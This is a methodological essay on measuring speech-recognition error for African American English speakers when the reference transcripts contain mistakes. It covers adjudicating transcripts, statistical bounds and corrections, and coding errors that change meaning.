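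Some evidence suggests that correcting a draft is safe. In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) made reference transcripts for online Spanish lessons by correcting Zoom's automatic captions. They compared parts of these with transcripts that other annotators had made from scratch, and found 92% agreement. They conclude that the corrections introduced no systematic differences.

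This is weak support, because the comparison covered less than six minutes of audio. At the corpus's average speaking rate, that is about 600 words, with 50 differences. To detect bias, we'd also need to know how many of the 50 match Zoom's original wording, which the comparison doesn't report. Zoom's captions were also poor, with a WER of 36% on the test lessons, so the correctors had to listen carefully. They might check a better draft less carefully and leave a larger share of its mistakes in the reference.

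Human transcripts bought from a supplier can have the same problem. According to *Human–machine collaboration in transcription*, Rev introduced a workflow in which its transcribers edit an ASR first draft. An evaluator who buys a reference transcript should therefore ask whether the transcribers will see an ASR draft and, if so, which system produced it.

If two transcriptions from scratch are too expensive, the evaluator could have people transcribe part of the sample without drafts and the rest with drafts, preferably from a system that isn't being tested. The evaluator can then check the reference by counting the words it shares with only one system, as Schrottenbacher and colleagues did. Some of those words will be correct, so the evaluator should listen to the recording before changing any of them.

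### Settling the differences

A third person who has also passed the dialect test should decide between the two transcripts, because the original transcribers may be too attached to their own work to do this well. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of people who mark errors in translations, found that reviewers changed their own earlier marks least, other people's more, and automatic ones most. The last result suggests that people don't always defer to a machine. A main benefit of the reviews seems to have been finding errors that the first round missed, so the third person should listen to the whole recording, including the parts where the transcripts agree.

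The adjudicator eventually has to see both versions, and each is a suggestion of what to hear. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) tested the effect of conflicting suggestions on 50 students. The audio was four seconds of heavy breathing from an emergency call by David Bain, a New Zealander later tried for murdering his family. Before seeing any suggestion, nobody heard "I shot the prick", but about a third heard "I can't breathe". In the group that saw "I shot the prick" first, about half accepted it, nearly all of them with confidence. The share who heard "I can't breathe" fell from 36% to 16%.

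An adjudicator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a decision is right. A safer method is for the adjudicator to write down what they hear in each passage before looking at the two versions, which shouldn't show who wrote them. As a check, another qualified person can decide a sample of the same cases with the versions in the opposite order. If many decisions differ, the adjudication is unreliable.

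Some words will remain unclear, and the reference should mark them. CORAAL's transcribers put slashes around uncertain guesses and may write one question mark per syllable for short stretches they can't understand. Without such a rule, transcribers may feel they have to write something. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, 38% of listeners heard no words in the breathing at first, but only 14% still heard none after a single suggestion. If the transcript of a noisy recording has no words marked as uncertain, that is a warning sign. If transcribers mark far more words as uncertain in one dialect than in another, at similar audio quality, that suggests they don't know the first dialect well enough.

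### One sentence, word by word

The Philadelphia test included the sentence "Mark sister friend been got married", which means that a friend of Mark's sister got married a long time ago. Suppose a speaker said this in an interview, and two transcribers wrote different versions. The transcripts and audio details in this example are invented.

| Transcriber A | Transcriber B | Rule and evidence | Decision |
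|---|---|---|---|
| Mark's | Mark | Write a possessive "s" only if it is audible. Here it would run into the "s" of "sister", and replaying doesn't settle it. | Accept either |
| sister's | sister | The same rule applies. There is clearly no "s" before "friend". | sister |
| friend | friend | Ignore accent, even if the speaker drops the "d". | friend |
| been | Ben | Use stress and context to choose between words that sound alike. The word has strong stress, there is no pause around it, and nobody called Ben appears in the interview. | been (marked as stressed) |
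| got | got | Keep the speaker's grammar. Don't change "been got married" to "got married" or "has been married". | got |
| married | married | The word is clear in the audio. | married |

Suppose an ASR system writes "Mark's sister's friend Ben got married". The output has one error in six words against A's transcript and two against B's. It would have no errors against a merged reference, because every word matches either A's or B's transcript. Against the adjudicated reference, it has two errors, "sister's" and "Ben", and only "Ben" changes the meaning.

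The procedure depends on at least one transcriber coming close to what the speaker said. One of the Philadelphia reporters wrote this sentence as "Wallets is the friend big". If that were one of only two versions, the adjudicator would in effect have a single transcript and should ask for another.

### What can settle the words

Nobody can be sure from the audio alone whether this speaker said "Mark" or "Mark's". With a scripted sentence, the evaluator knows the intended word, provided someone checks that the reader followed the script. Scripts are therefore the best way to test the procedure. The evaluator can mix scripted recordings in with the natural ones and see how often the adjudicated text matches the script. But reading aloud removes much of what makes real speech difficult to transcribe. In Markl and Lai's diaries, people who seemed to be reading from notes were more fluent and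 tended to have lower error rates. Good results on scripts don't prove that references for testimony are equally accurate.

CORAAL contains natural speech transcribed by people who know the dialect. It includes over 220 speakers, according to ORAAL (2023), the project that publishes it. For the interviews in the 2018 release, an undergraduate assistant made the first transcript, and a graduate student in linguistics then listened to the entire recording and corrected the text. Finally, the team marked private details for removal and fixed remaining inconsistencies.

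This is careful work, but the transcription isn't independent, because the graduate student saw the first version and could have been primed by its mistakes. For some of the recordings from around 1968, the team also consulted older transcripts for words they couldn't make out. Kendall and Farrington reject the idea that transcription yields a single "correct" result. CORAAL's transcripts are probably the best existing reference for AAE interviews, and an evaluator could estimate their accuracy by having qualified people transcribe a sample again without seeing the existing transcripts. But they can't establish what a witness said in court. Some ASR systems may also have trained on the corpus, because it is public.

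Speakers know things that no transcriber does, such as whether Mark's sister has a friend called Ben. Oral historians often ask them to review their transcripts. The Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (2022) has the narrator (the person interviewed) review the transcript after staff have checked and edited it. But speakers may approve what they wish they had said. Heuser and colleagues note that someone in an interview or a trial might prefer to see their reduced forms written out in full. To limit this, the evaluator can play the passage to the speaker and ask what they said before showing them any transcript.

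In a legal dispute, speakers may also have forgotten their exact words or have a reason to deny them, so an objection to the transcript doesn't prove an error. It is still a good reason to go back to the recording. Rachel Jeantel, a witness in the Zimmerman trial, said the transcript of her deposition was wrong. Jones listened to the tape and agreed with her, and the linguists John Rickford and Sharese King reached the same conclusion.

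Experts in the dialect can settle questions of grammar. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal in which a judge thought "he finna shoot me" might mean "he was finna shoot me". AAE speakers can leave out "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. Experts are less useful when the sound is unclear. At Bain's retrial in 2009, phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he had not said "I shot the prick", but they disagreed about what he had said instead. Fraser and Kinoshita note that the four-second passage may contain no words. It was cut from the recording before the jury heard it. An evaluator should likewise leave speech like this out of the score.

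## Estimating true error from a flawed reference

An adjudicated reference takes at least three qualified people to make, so few evaluators can produce one for every recording in an audit. Most recordings will have only an ordinary transcript, such as the certified transcript that a court treats as the official record. How well an evaluator can estimate true error from a score against that transcript depends on what else the evaluator knows or can find out.

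### Bounds from the reference error

Even if the only extra information is an estimate of how often the reference is wrong, we can put limits on the true error, because edits behave like distances. Suppose a system's output is 12 edits away from the reference, and the reference is 17 edits away from what the speaker said. Going from the output to the speech by way of the reference takes 29 edits, so the direct route takes at most 29. It also takes at least 5, because if it took 4, we could get from the reference to the speech by way of the output in 16 edits instead of 17.

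Mathematicians call this rule the triangle inequality. For true error *s*, measured error *d* and reference error *r*, it gives

|*d* − *r*| ≤ *s* ≤ *d* + *r*

Suppose an audit measures an error of 12% for both AAE and SAE speakers. The table again uses reference errors of 17.1% for AAE (from Jones and Kalbfeld) and 5% for SAE.

| Speakers | *d* | *r* | Lowest possible *s* | Highest possible *s* |
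|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 12% | 17.1% | 5.1% | 29.1% |
| SAE | 12% | 5% | 7% | 17% |

The scores are equal, but the system could be anywhere from 22.1 points worse to 11.9 points better for AAE speakers. The audit therefore doesn't show which group the system serves better.

The highest value for AAE speakers would require the system to copy every mistake in the reference and make all its other mistakes on words that the reference has right. The lowest would require the system to be right wherever it differs from the reference. Neither is likely, but the score alone can't rule them out. The range grows further if *r* is uncertain. If the reference error for AAE could be between 10% and 20%, the true error could be between 0% and 32%. It could be as low as 0% because a perfect system would score 12% against a reference with an error of 12%.

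Bounds can be much narrower in other fields. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) reexamined a rapid COVID-19 test that its developers had compared with a laboratory (PCR) test. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the people whom the laboratory test identified as infected. If the laboratory test detects only 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, those misses amount to 13.9% of all infected people. If the rapid test also missed everyone in the remaining 10%, its true miss rate would be 23.9%. The data limit how many of that 10% it could have caught, so the true rate would be at least 20%, which is still higher than the published rate.

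These bounds are narrow because the laboratory test makes few mistakes, all of one kind. They are much wider when the reference comes from a transcriber who gets one word in six wrong.

Obradović also shows how an extra assumption, the "tendency to wrongly agree", can narrow the range. It assumes that when the reference is wrong, the test under evaluation is more likely than not to make the same mistake. A transcription system would then copy more than half of the reference's mistakes, so its true error would be above its measured error. The range for AAE speakers would shrink to between 12% and 29.1%. But Lebryk and colleagues found copying rates mostly below half on parliamentary speeches, so an evaluator would need separate evidence before making this assumption.

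### When the transcripts differ in length

The triangle inequality holds for edit counts, but WER divides the count by the reference's length, so the bounds can fail if the transcriber omitted or added words.

Suppose a speaker says ten words and the transcriber writes down only five of them, all correctly. The reference error is 50%. A system that gets all ten words right has five insertions against a five-word reference, so its measured error is 100%. The formula would put its true error at 50% or more, although the system made no mistakes. If we count edits instead of using percentages, the output and the speech are both five edits from the reference, so the true number of errors is between zero and ten. That range includes the correct value, zero.

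In *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, Fisman, Grogin and Margalit (2022) explain that the inequality also fails if we divide by the longer text, the shorter text or the sum of the two lengths. They prove that it holds if we divide by the length of the alignment (matched words plus edits), provided that every edit has the same cost. However, we couldn't compare the resulting scores with published WERs. It is simpler to work out the bounds as counts, then divide by the number of words spoken.

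Suppose the speakers said 1,000 words and the reference has 900. A 12% WER against the reference is 108 edits, and a 17.1% error in the reference itself is 171. The system therefore made between 63 and 279 errors, so its true error is between 6.3% and 27.9%. Adding and subtracting the percentages directly would give 5.1% to 29.1%. The two ranges are close because the texts are similar in length. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), which documents software for comparing texts and other data, also notes that violations of the triangle inequality are infrequent when lengths vary little. Short answers such as "yeah" are a greater risk because one missing word can halve the length of the reference.

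### Correcting the score with an adjudicated sample

These bounds are too wide to settle many audits. An evaluator can estimate the true error much more precisely by paying for adjudicated references on a few hundred utterances.

Suppose a system has a measured error of 12.0% on 5,000 utterances scored against official transcripts. The evaluator draws another 400 utterances at random from the same recordings, and qualified transcribers make an adjudicated reference for them. On those 400, the system's error is 12.5% against the official transcripts and 6.5% against the adjudicated reference. The official transcripts overstated the error by 6.0 points, so the corrected estimate for the whole audit is 12.0 − 6.0, or 6.0%.

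This works whatever the reason for the transcribers' mistakes, and whether or not the system shares them. The 6.0 points are an estimate of *r* − *a* − *b* in the earlier formula for *d*, which is the whole effect of the reference on the score, so the evaluator doesn't need to know *r*, *a* or *b* separately. Because that effect depends on the system, an evaluator comparing several systems needs to score each one against both references, but can use the same 400 adjudicated utterances for all of them.

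The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the difference between the two scores varies from one utterance to the next. If that difference has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 20 / √400, or about 2 points. The true error is then probably between 4% and 8%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of this calculation for a researcher who can easily get predictions for many cases but has trustworthy measurements for only a few. The researcher averages the predictions over the large set, then subtracts their average error (the "rectifier") in the small set. This uses the information in the predictions without the bias that can come from treating them as correct. When the researcher is estimating an average, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

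In an audit, the "prediction" for an utterance is its error rate against the official transcript, *f*, and the trustworthy measurement is its error rate against the adjudicated reference, *Y*. With *N* utterances in the large set and *n* in the small one, the 95% interval is

(average *f* in the large set) − (average of *f* − *Y* in the small set) ± 1.96 × √(σ²₍f−Y₎ / *n* + σ²₍f₎ / *N*)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in its subscript. If σ₍f₎ is 25 points, the margin in the example is 2.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 400 adjudicated utterances, so scoring more recordings against the official transcripts would hardly help.

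The evaluator could also ignore the 5,000 utterances and report the 6.5% from the adjudicated sample. This can even be more precise. *PPI++* (2023), which refines the method, points out that poor predictions can make the interval wider than one based on the trustworthy measurements alone. Its solution is to choose a weight, λ, that determines how far to rely on the predictions. In our example, the weighted estimate is

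6.5% + λ × (12.0% − 12.5%)

The part in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the whole set. The error rate measured against the official transcripts was half a point higher on the 400 utterances than on the 5,000, so the estimate for the whole set should come down. The estimate is 6.0% with the full correction (λ = 1) and 6.5%, the sample average, with no correction (λ = 0). The table assumes that *Y* has a standard deviation of 18 points.

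| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Official transcripts only | 12.0% | ±0.7 points |
| Adjudicated sample only | 6.5% | ±1.8 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 6.0% | ±2.1 points |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.41) | 6.3% | ±1.4 points |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error but is the furthest from the truth. Its margin covers only the random variation in which utterances were audited, and more recordings would not reveal the mistakes in the transcripts. The full correction does slightly worse than the sample alone, while the weighted correction does better than either. The evaluator would need about 210 more adjudicated utterances to match the weighted correction's margin without the official transcripts.

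Researchers now use the same correction when one language model grades another's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate of a model's accuracy is unbiased for samples of any size, as long as the two samples are independent. A small sample therefore makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

### Practical problems with the sample

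The formula averages the error rates of individual utterances, which is different from the overall WER. Suppose one utterance has 2 words and another has 18, and the system makes one error in each. The average error rate is 28%, but the overall WER is 2/20, or 10%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in search engines, where people judge individual documents but the metric applies to a whole query. For WER, the evaluator can estimate the average number of errors and the average number of words spoken per utterance, correct each estimate separately, then divide errors by words. This also solves the problem of transcripts with different lengths.

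The margin is also accurate only if the utterances are independent, but utterances by the same person tend to have similar error rates. Suppose the 400 utterances come from 20 speakers, 20 from each, and the correlation between utterances by the same speaker is 0.1. By the usual formula from survey research, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the margin grows from 2 points to about 3.4. Taking one utterance from each of 400 speakers would avoid this, but few audits have that many speakers.

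The sample has to be random. If the evaluator picks utterances that look wrong, the correction will be too large for the rest of the audit. Dropping utterances that the adjudicators found difficult also biases the sample, though less obviously, because the official transcripts are probably worst on those utterances.

The adjudicated reference will also contain some mistakes, but the triangle inequality limits their effect on the estimate. If 2% of its words are wrong, the true error could be up to 2 points higher or lower than the estimate, in addition to the sampling margin.

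### Why each group needs its own sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the large and small sets come from the same population. An evaluator breaks this assumption by drawing one sample from all speakers and applying the average correction to each group, and the result can't be used to compare the groups.

Suppose the measured error is 12% for both AAE and SAE speakers, but the true error is 18% for AAE speakers and 10% for SAE speakers. If the groups are the same size, the average true error is 14%, so a pooled correction adds 2 points to each group's measured error. Both groups now appear to have an error of 14%, and the 8-point gap is still hidden. A pooled correction moves both groups' errors by the same amount, so it can't change the measured gap between them.

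The sample for each group should be large enough to estimate that group's error rate by itself. If 10% of the speakers in an audit speak AAE and the evaluator adjudicates 400 utterances in proportion, only 40 will be in AAE, and the margin of error for that group will be over 6 points. Adjudicating an equal number from each group is better. Estimating the gap between two groups takes more utterances than estimating one group's score with the same precision. With 400 utterances per group and a margin of 2 points for each, the margin for the gap is about 2.8 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 770 utterances per group.

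The evaluator can divide the groups further, for example by how noisy the recording is or how many AAE features the speaker uses. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that sampling separately from such subgroups gave considerably narrower intervals when either the automatic grader or the evaluated model performed better in some subgroups than in others. The accuracy of official AAE transcripts probably varies between subgroups too, since the Philadelphia reporters' errors were concentrated in a minority of sentences.

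### Testing how much the conclusion depends on assumptions

Sometimes an adjudicated sample is impossible, for instance because a court has kept the transcripts but not the recordings. The evaluator can then do a sensitivity analysis, which means trying different assumptions about the missing information to see which ones would change the conclusion.

Fogliato and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending and that evaluators can check only against arrest records. They used α for the share of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested, and calculated what the tool's true error rates could be for each value. To simplify the calculations, they assumed that nobody was arrested for an offense they didn't commit, and that the arrest records of Black defendants were accurate. They call both assumptions implausible, but the second matters less than it seems because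 α can also stand for how much more often white reoffenders escape arrest than Black reoffenders do.

By the arrest records, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. If police had failed to arrest some white reoffenders, the effect on these two disparities would depend on how COMPAS had rated those people:

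- If it rated fewer than 23% of them as high risk, the true false alarm rate for white defendants would be higher than the measured one, and closer to the rate for Black defendants.
- If it rated more than 52% of them as high risk, the true miss rate for white defendants would be lower than the measured one, and again closer to the rate for Black defendants.
- Between 23% and 52%, both disparities would be larger than they appeared.

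The first two conditions can't both hold, so unrecorded offenses by white defendants can't explain away both disparities by moving each one toward zero. This is true for any value of α, so the result doesn't rely on a guess about policing.

Other conclusions were much more fragile. COMPAS appeared to be well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race. But in one statistical test, 20 unrecorded white reoffenders would have been enough to overturn this finding if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. It took 30 when Fogliato and colleagues assumed that no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any score were unrecorded.

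Label error can also make a fair tool look unfair. A tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared poorly calibrated by race. The apparent bias could have disappeared if 1,001 white offenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had reoffended without being arrested.

Because the method makes so few assumptions, some ranges are too wide to be useful. One measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend. The measured AUC was about 0.69 for both races. With α at 12%, the true value for white defendants could be from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

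For transcription, the two unknowns to vary are the reference error and the copying rate, the share of the reference's mistakes that the system also makes. If the system and the reference never make different mistakes on the same word, the formula for *d* becomes

*s* = *d* − *r* + 2 × (copying rate) × *r*

The table shows the true error for a measured error of 12%.

| Reference error | 30% copied | 50% copied | 70% copied | 90% copied |
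|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| 17.1% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 25.7% |

Suppose again that both groups have a measured error of 12%. If the reference error for SAE is 5% and the system copies 30% of those mistakes, the true error for SAE speakers is 10%. If the reference error for AAE is 17.1%, the true error for AAE speakers exceeds 10% if the system copies more than 44% of the mistakes in their transcripts. If the reference error for AAE is 10% instead, this threshold is 40%. Because the threshold changes little, the evaluator should focus more on finding out how much the system copies than on the exact reference error.

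Some of the copying rates on parliamentary speeches were above the turning point and others were below it, so they don't show which group the system serves better. But the evaluator can report that the answer depends on the copying rate. A reader who knows that the developer trained the system on transcripts by the same company's transcribers would have reason to expect a high rate.

### Estimating error without a trusted reference

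Medical researchers often have two tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it. Latent class models treat whether a person has the disease as an unobserved, or "latent", class and estimate both tests' error rates from how often the tests agree.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers give them to two populations with different rates of the disease. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of sick people in each population. People in each population fall into four categories (positive on both tests, on neither, on only the first, or on only the second). The four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers, and two populations provide the six needed.

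Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis skin tests, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method came close without using the cultures. This check isn't fully independent, because the sanatorium data and the culture results came from the same earlier study.

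An evaluator could treat an official transcript and an ASR transcript as the two tests of whether the speaker used habitual "be" in each sentence. The calculation would then give the error rates of both without anyone listening to the recordings, but only if two assumptions hold, and both are likely to fail.

One assumption is that each test has the same error rates in both populations. If the populations are AAE and SAE speakers, this rules out the bias that the audit is meant to detect. The evaluator could instead use two groups of AAE speakers who use habitual "be" at different rates, but would still have to assume that transcribers are equally accurate on both.

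The other assumption, which is harder to avoid, is that the two tests make their errors independently, given the truth. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests for livestock, explains that if we already know whether an animal is infected, learning the result of one test shouldn't change what we expect from the other. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

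An ASR system trained on human transcripts isn't independent of human transcribers, which is probably why Rev's ASR output was closest to the transcripts of Rev's own transcribers in Heuser and colleagues' comparison. Even without shared training, people and software may fail on the same unclear or unfamiliar sentences. Walker's finding that both made more mistakes on Black English is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that they miss the same words.

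As a simplified example, suppose speakers use habitual "be" 1,000 times. The official transcripts keep 700 of these and the ASR system keeps 600, and neither adds any that the speakers didn't say. If their errors were independent, about 420 instances would appear in both. But they often miss "be" in the same sentences, so 550 appear in both.

The evaluator doesn't know that the true total is 1,000. The official transcripts contain 550 of the 600 uses that the ASR system found, so an evaluator who assumes that the two sources make errors independently will conclude that the official transcripts keep 92% of all uses. By the same reasoning, the ASR system keeps 550 of 700, or 79%. The true figures are 70% and 60%. The estimates rise as the two sources share more mistakes, and here both missed the same 250 uses, while the calculation implies only about 14 shared misses.

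Simulations of medical tests show the same bias. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick people. A model that assumed the tests made errors independently typically overestimated the share of sick people that those two tests detected. The median error was 9.4 percentage points, and in some cases the error was close to 40.

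Researchers often look for such dependence by checking how well the model fits the data, but this worked badly. The most common check identified the dependent pair of tests in only 12.1% of datasets, and in 64.9% it wrongly picked the two tests that were independent of each other. In a transcription audit, such a check might lead an evaluator to distrust two independent transcribers who know AAE instead of the official transcript and the ASR system that shares its mistakes. With only two tests and two populations, this check is impossible, because the model uses all six numbers for its estimates and none are left to test its fit.

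A model can allow for dependence if the evaluator knows in advance which tests share errors. But Okkaoglu and colleagues note that allowing for dependence between every pair usually leaves too many unknowns to estimate. In transcription, everyone works from the same audio, so it is hard to name a pair whose errors can safely be assumed independent.

### Choosing among the methods

If the recordings exist and qualified transcribers are available, the evaluator should correct the score with a random adjudicated sample from each group. With the standard deviation used above, even 25 utterances from different speakers would give a margin of about 8 points on either side, compared with 12 from the triangle bounds for AAE speakers. Margins from so few utterances are rough, however.

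Without a sample, the evaluator should report bounds for each group, using the full range of plausible reference errors. If the bounds overlap, the audit can't determine which group the system serves better, and a sensitivity analysis should show what copying rate would change which group appears better served. An evaluator with no credible estimate of the reference error can still run the analysis, but should present the results as possibilities, not as an estimate.

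Latent class models are suitable only when there is good reason to think the transcripts' errors are independent. Using them on a human transcript and the output of an ASR system trained on human transcripts will probably make both look more accurate than they are.

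## Counting errors that change meaning

An evaluator with an adjudicated sample can estimate how many words a system gets wrong, but not how much the errors matter. A transcript with only harmless errors can have the same WER as one that changes the meaning of the testimony.

| Speaker said | System wrote | Edits | WER | WER with contractions expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| um I I saw him | I saw him | two deletions | 40% | 40% |
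| They be at the house | They're at the house | one substitution, one deletion | 40% | 20% |

Leaving out "um" and the repeated "I" doesn't affect what the witness claims to have seen. But "They be at the house" means they are usually there, and the system changed it to say they are there now. Evaluators often expand contractions before scoring, so that a system doesn't lose points for writing "they're" instead of "they are". Here, that leaves the change from "be" to "are" as the only error, so the transcript that changes the witness's meaning scores better than the one that only leaves out "um" and the repeated "I".

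Jones and Kalbfeld report that a court reporter in the Philadelphia experiment heard "he don't be in that neighborhood" and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". That is four edits on six words, a WER of 67%. The speaker said that a man isn't usually in a certain place, but in the transcript the speaker and others are going to be there. The reporter paraphrased the sentence as "We are going to be in this neighborhood", so the error was a misunderstanding and not a typing mistake.

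A smaller error could have done more damage. If the reporter had left out only "don't", the WER would have been 17%, but the transcript would have meant that the man was regularly in the neighborhood.

### A coding scheme

To measure harm, people have to read the errors and record what each one changed. Jones and Kalbfeld did this for who, what, when and where, and found that at least one of these changed in 31% of transcriptions. The scheme below covers those four and adds negation, certainty, invented text and speaker. Some of the examples are invented.

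| Code | What the error changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who did something, or to whom | "he" → "we" |
| Action | What happened | "she paid him" → "she played him" |
| Negation | Whether it happened | "I can't see" → "I can see" |
| Time | When, how often, or whether it is still true | "They be at the house" → "They're at the house" |
| Place | Where it happened | "that neighborhood" → "this neighborhood" |
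| Certainty | How sure the speaker was | "I guess the car was blue" → "The car was blue" |
| Invented text | Adds a statement that nobody made | silence → "I was there" |
| Speaker | Who said the words | a witness's "yeah" appears as the lawyer's |

One error can have several codes. The neighborhood sentence gets four (person, negation, time and place), but it should count only once in the total of sentences with changed meaning. A missing "um" usually gets none. If the transcript is gibberish, coders can mark what the reader can no longer recover and note that the problem is obvious. Speaker errors matter most in recordings with several voices, such as the police video Walker studied.

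Some of these errors are easy to overlook because they produce good English. Markl and Lai found that Google's ASR often replaced a word with another form of it that also fitted the sentence, such as the present tense for the past. They also point out that confusing "can" and "can't" could seriously disrupt communication.

Coders should also rate how serious each error is. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians rate 298 mistranscribed patient remarks on whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. A rating of 0 meant no change, 1 meant a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 meant a change with significant impact. In a legal audit, coders could rate whether someone with only the transcript would misunderstand what the witness said.

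Coders need to understand AAE, or they will miss errors that change meaning. If a speaker says "They be at the house", meaning they are usually there, and a system writes "They're at the house", a coder who takes "be" for a careless "is" will record no change in meaning. The Philadelphia court reporters could often transcribe a sentence without understanding it, so a transcription test isn't enough to choose coders. They should also have to explain what AAE sentences mean.

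### Coding blind and measuring agreement

Coders should compare each transcript with the adjudicated reference, because an official transcript may contain the same error as the transcript being coded. They shouldn't know the speaker's name or race, or which system or person produced the transcript. They will still recognize AAE from its grammar, so the coding can't be completely blind.

As a further precaution, evaluators can show coders the two versions in random order, without saying which is the reference, and ask whether the versions mean the same thing. Coders then can't favor the version they know to be correct. They can add the codes for invented text and speaker after learning which version is which. Coders also need some context. Ellis and colleagues showed the clinicians the doctor's two previous turns and the patient's most recent one.

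Two people should code every sentence independently. The clinicians in *WER is Unaware* agreed on 79% of cases and mostly disagreed over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. They then met to settle their differences. Evaluators who do the same should report their agreement rate from before the meeting.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most sentences have no meaning-changing error, because two coders who almost always answer "no change" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

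κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders look for negation errors in 100 sentences. Each flags five, but only three are the same. They agree on 96 sentences, the three that both flagged and the 93 that neither did. By chance, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58.

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree, if one answer is much more common than the other. For this reason, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement among three native AAE speakers, who judged whether AAE tweets and their standard versions had the same meaning. They gave the same answer in 91.3% of cases, with an AC1 of 0.86. In the negation example, AC1 would be about 0.96, even though the coders agreed on only three of the seven sentences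 that either of them flagged. The evaluator should report those counts too, since the flagged sentences are the ones that matter.

Low agreement between annotators may mean that the question is hard to answer. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) had two annotators judge whether speakers had dropped the last consonant of words such as "test". The annotators agreed on 60.3% of 2,714 words, with a kappa of 0.18. Judgments with agreement this low can't support a comparison between groups.

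### Reporting rates by group

The random sample must include sentences that the system got entirely right. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and added some with high error rates. This gave them more errors to test metrics on, but the share of serious errors in their sample isn't the share in ordinary consultations.

A useful main result is the percentage of utterances in which at least one error changed the meaning. If coders find 40 such utterances out of 400 by AAE speakers and 20 out of 400 by SAE speakers, the rates are 10% and 5%. The 95% margin of error on the 5-point gap is about 3.6 points if the utterances are independent. The evaluator should also give the rate per 1,000 words spoken, because a longer utterance has more chances to contain an error.

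The counts for individual codes will be much smaller. Six negation errors in one group and three in the other would be weak evidence of a difference. Results by code still show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, and an evaluator who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly.

### Testing one feature at a time

A random sample may contain very few uses of a feature such as habitual "be", so a feature test collects many examples and measures how often the system transcribes them correctly. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this for habitual "be" in CORAAL's interviews. They found 3,635 uses of "be" and tagged each by hand as habitual or not. After removing uses by interviewers who weren't Black, they had 376 habitual uses and 2,974 others, as in "I will be going there tomorrow".

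The study tested Google Cloud Speech and DeepSpeech, an open system from Mozilla. Checking only whether the output contained "be" would have missed some errors. If a speaker says "I be in my office by 7:30" and the system writes "I'll be in my office by 7:30", the "be" is still there, but the sentence now describes a plan instead of a habit. WER would count this as one error in seven words.

Martin and Tang therefore marked an output as wrong if it lacked "be". For the other outputs, they used software to compare the grammar around "be" with the reference, and marked the output as correct if the grammar or the words on either side matched. They judged the remaining cases by hand, accepting a habitual "be" only if the output kept the habitual meaning. They also ran each system on both the utterance between two pauses and the speaker's whole turn.

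| System and audio | Habitual "be" correct | Other "be" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, utterance | 32.7% | 71.6% |
| Google, whole turn | 28.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSpeech, utterance | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| DeepSpeech, whole turn | 14.9% | 49.3% |

The gap remained after adjustment for noise, speech rate and the amount of context. When given a whole speaking turn, Google's system did better on ordinary "be" but slightly worse on habitual "be". The added context may have made it rely more on standard grammar, although DeepSpeech improved on both.

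The systems also transcribed the words around habitual "be" less accurately. In single utterances, Google's WER was 55% on the words before habitual "be" and 37% on the words before other uses of "be". Much of this difference seems to come from errors on "be" spreading to nearby words. Once Martin and Tang accounted for whether the system got "be" right, the effect was smaller, and for Google it was no longer significant on whole turns. They concluded that WER may not be the best measure of ASR accuracy, because an error on one kind of word can have a greater impact than WER captures.

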